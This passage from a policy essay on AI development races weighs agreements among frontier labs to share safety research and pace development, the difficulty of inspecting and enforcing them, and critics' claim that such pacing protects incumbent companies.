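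An agreement of this kind can work even if some labs don't join. If four labs out of six share their safety research, all six become somewhat safer. It can also work without perfect inspections, because a lab that skips its contribution for a year has only saved some money, and the others can withhold its reward once they notice.

If labs mainly race for a prize, modest rewards won't help, since a lab that expects to win everything can do without government contracts. It needs assurance that no rival is secretly pulling ahead. Inspectors have to discover a hidden project while there is still time to respond, which is harder if progress is fast. If they find it too late, the cheating lab may already be too strong to punish.

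An agreement also needs nearly every capable lab to join, because a single one outside it could take the prize while the members waited. Getting them to join should be easier than it is with emissions cuts, since only a handful of companies in two countries are near the frontier, whereas nearly two hundred countries emit greenhouse gases. But the cost of reaching any given level of AI is falling quickly, so a long-lasting agreement would have to bring in more developers each year or restrict their access to chips.

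Sharing safety research can make the race worse, because a reckless lab may use it to go faster. But labs that hide their methods to stop rivals from gaining on them also withhold knowledge that could prevent an accident elsewhere. Any generous programme of sharing would therefore have to come with an agreement on speed, unless the shared knowledge was of little use for building stronger models.

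### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Critics suspect that leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect them from competition. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, quoted by The AI Daily Brief, found it outrageous that America's two leading labs wanted constraints on the whole sector. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says in its subtitle that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

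Theory partly supports this suspicion. Two rivals in Tullock's contest both profit from agreeing to spend less, even though the contest poses no danger that the agreement could reduce. Companies could therefore want a truce even if AI were harmless, so their support for one is weak evidence that it would make anyone safer. Rules can also keep newcomers out, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for four layers of controls, while a start-up might not be able to.

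Amodei replied to the general charge in August, saying that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains and that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). This is a good answer if the rules apply only at the frontier. If no company could build a model beyond a certain level of capability until evaluators were satisfied that it was safe, the leaders would have to wait at that level while smaller companies and open models caught up, and the leaders' prices would probably fall. An equal speed limit for everyone would instead keep the companies in their present order for as long as it lasted.

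Gan thinks that antitrust authorities can distinguish agreements on research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Authorities would also have to consider that companies meeting to discuss how fast to develop their next models could easily discuss what to charge for them. Governments could reduce this danger by setting the limit themselves and letting independent evaluators enforce it, which would give the companies less reason to negotiate in private.
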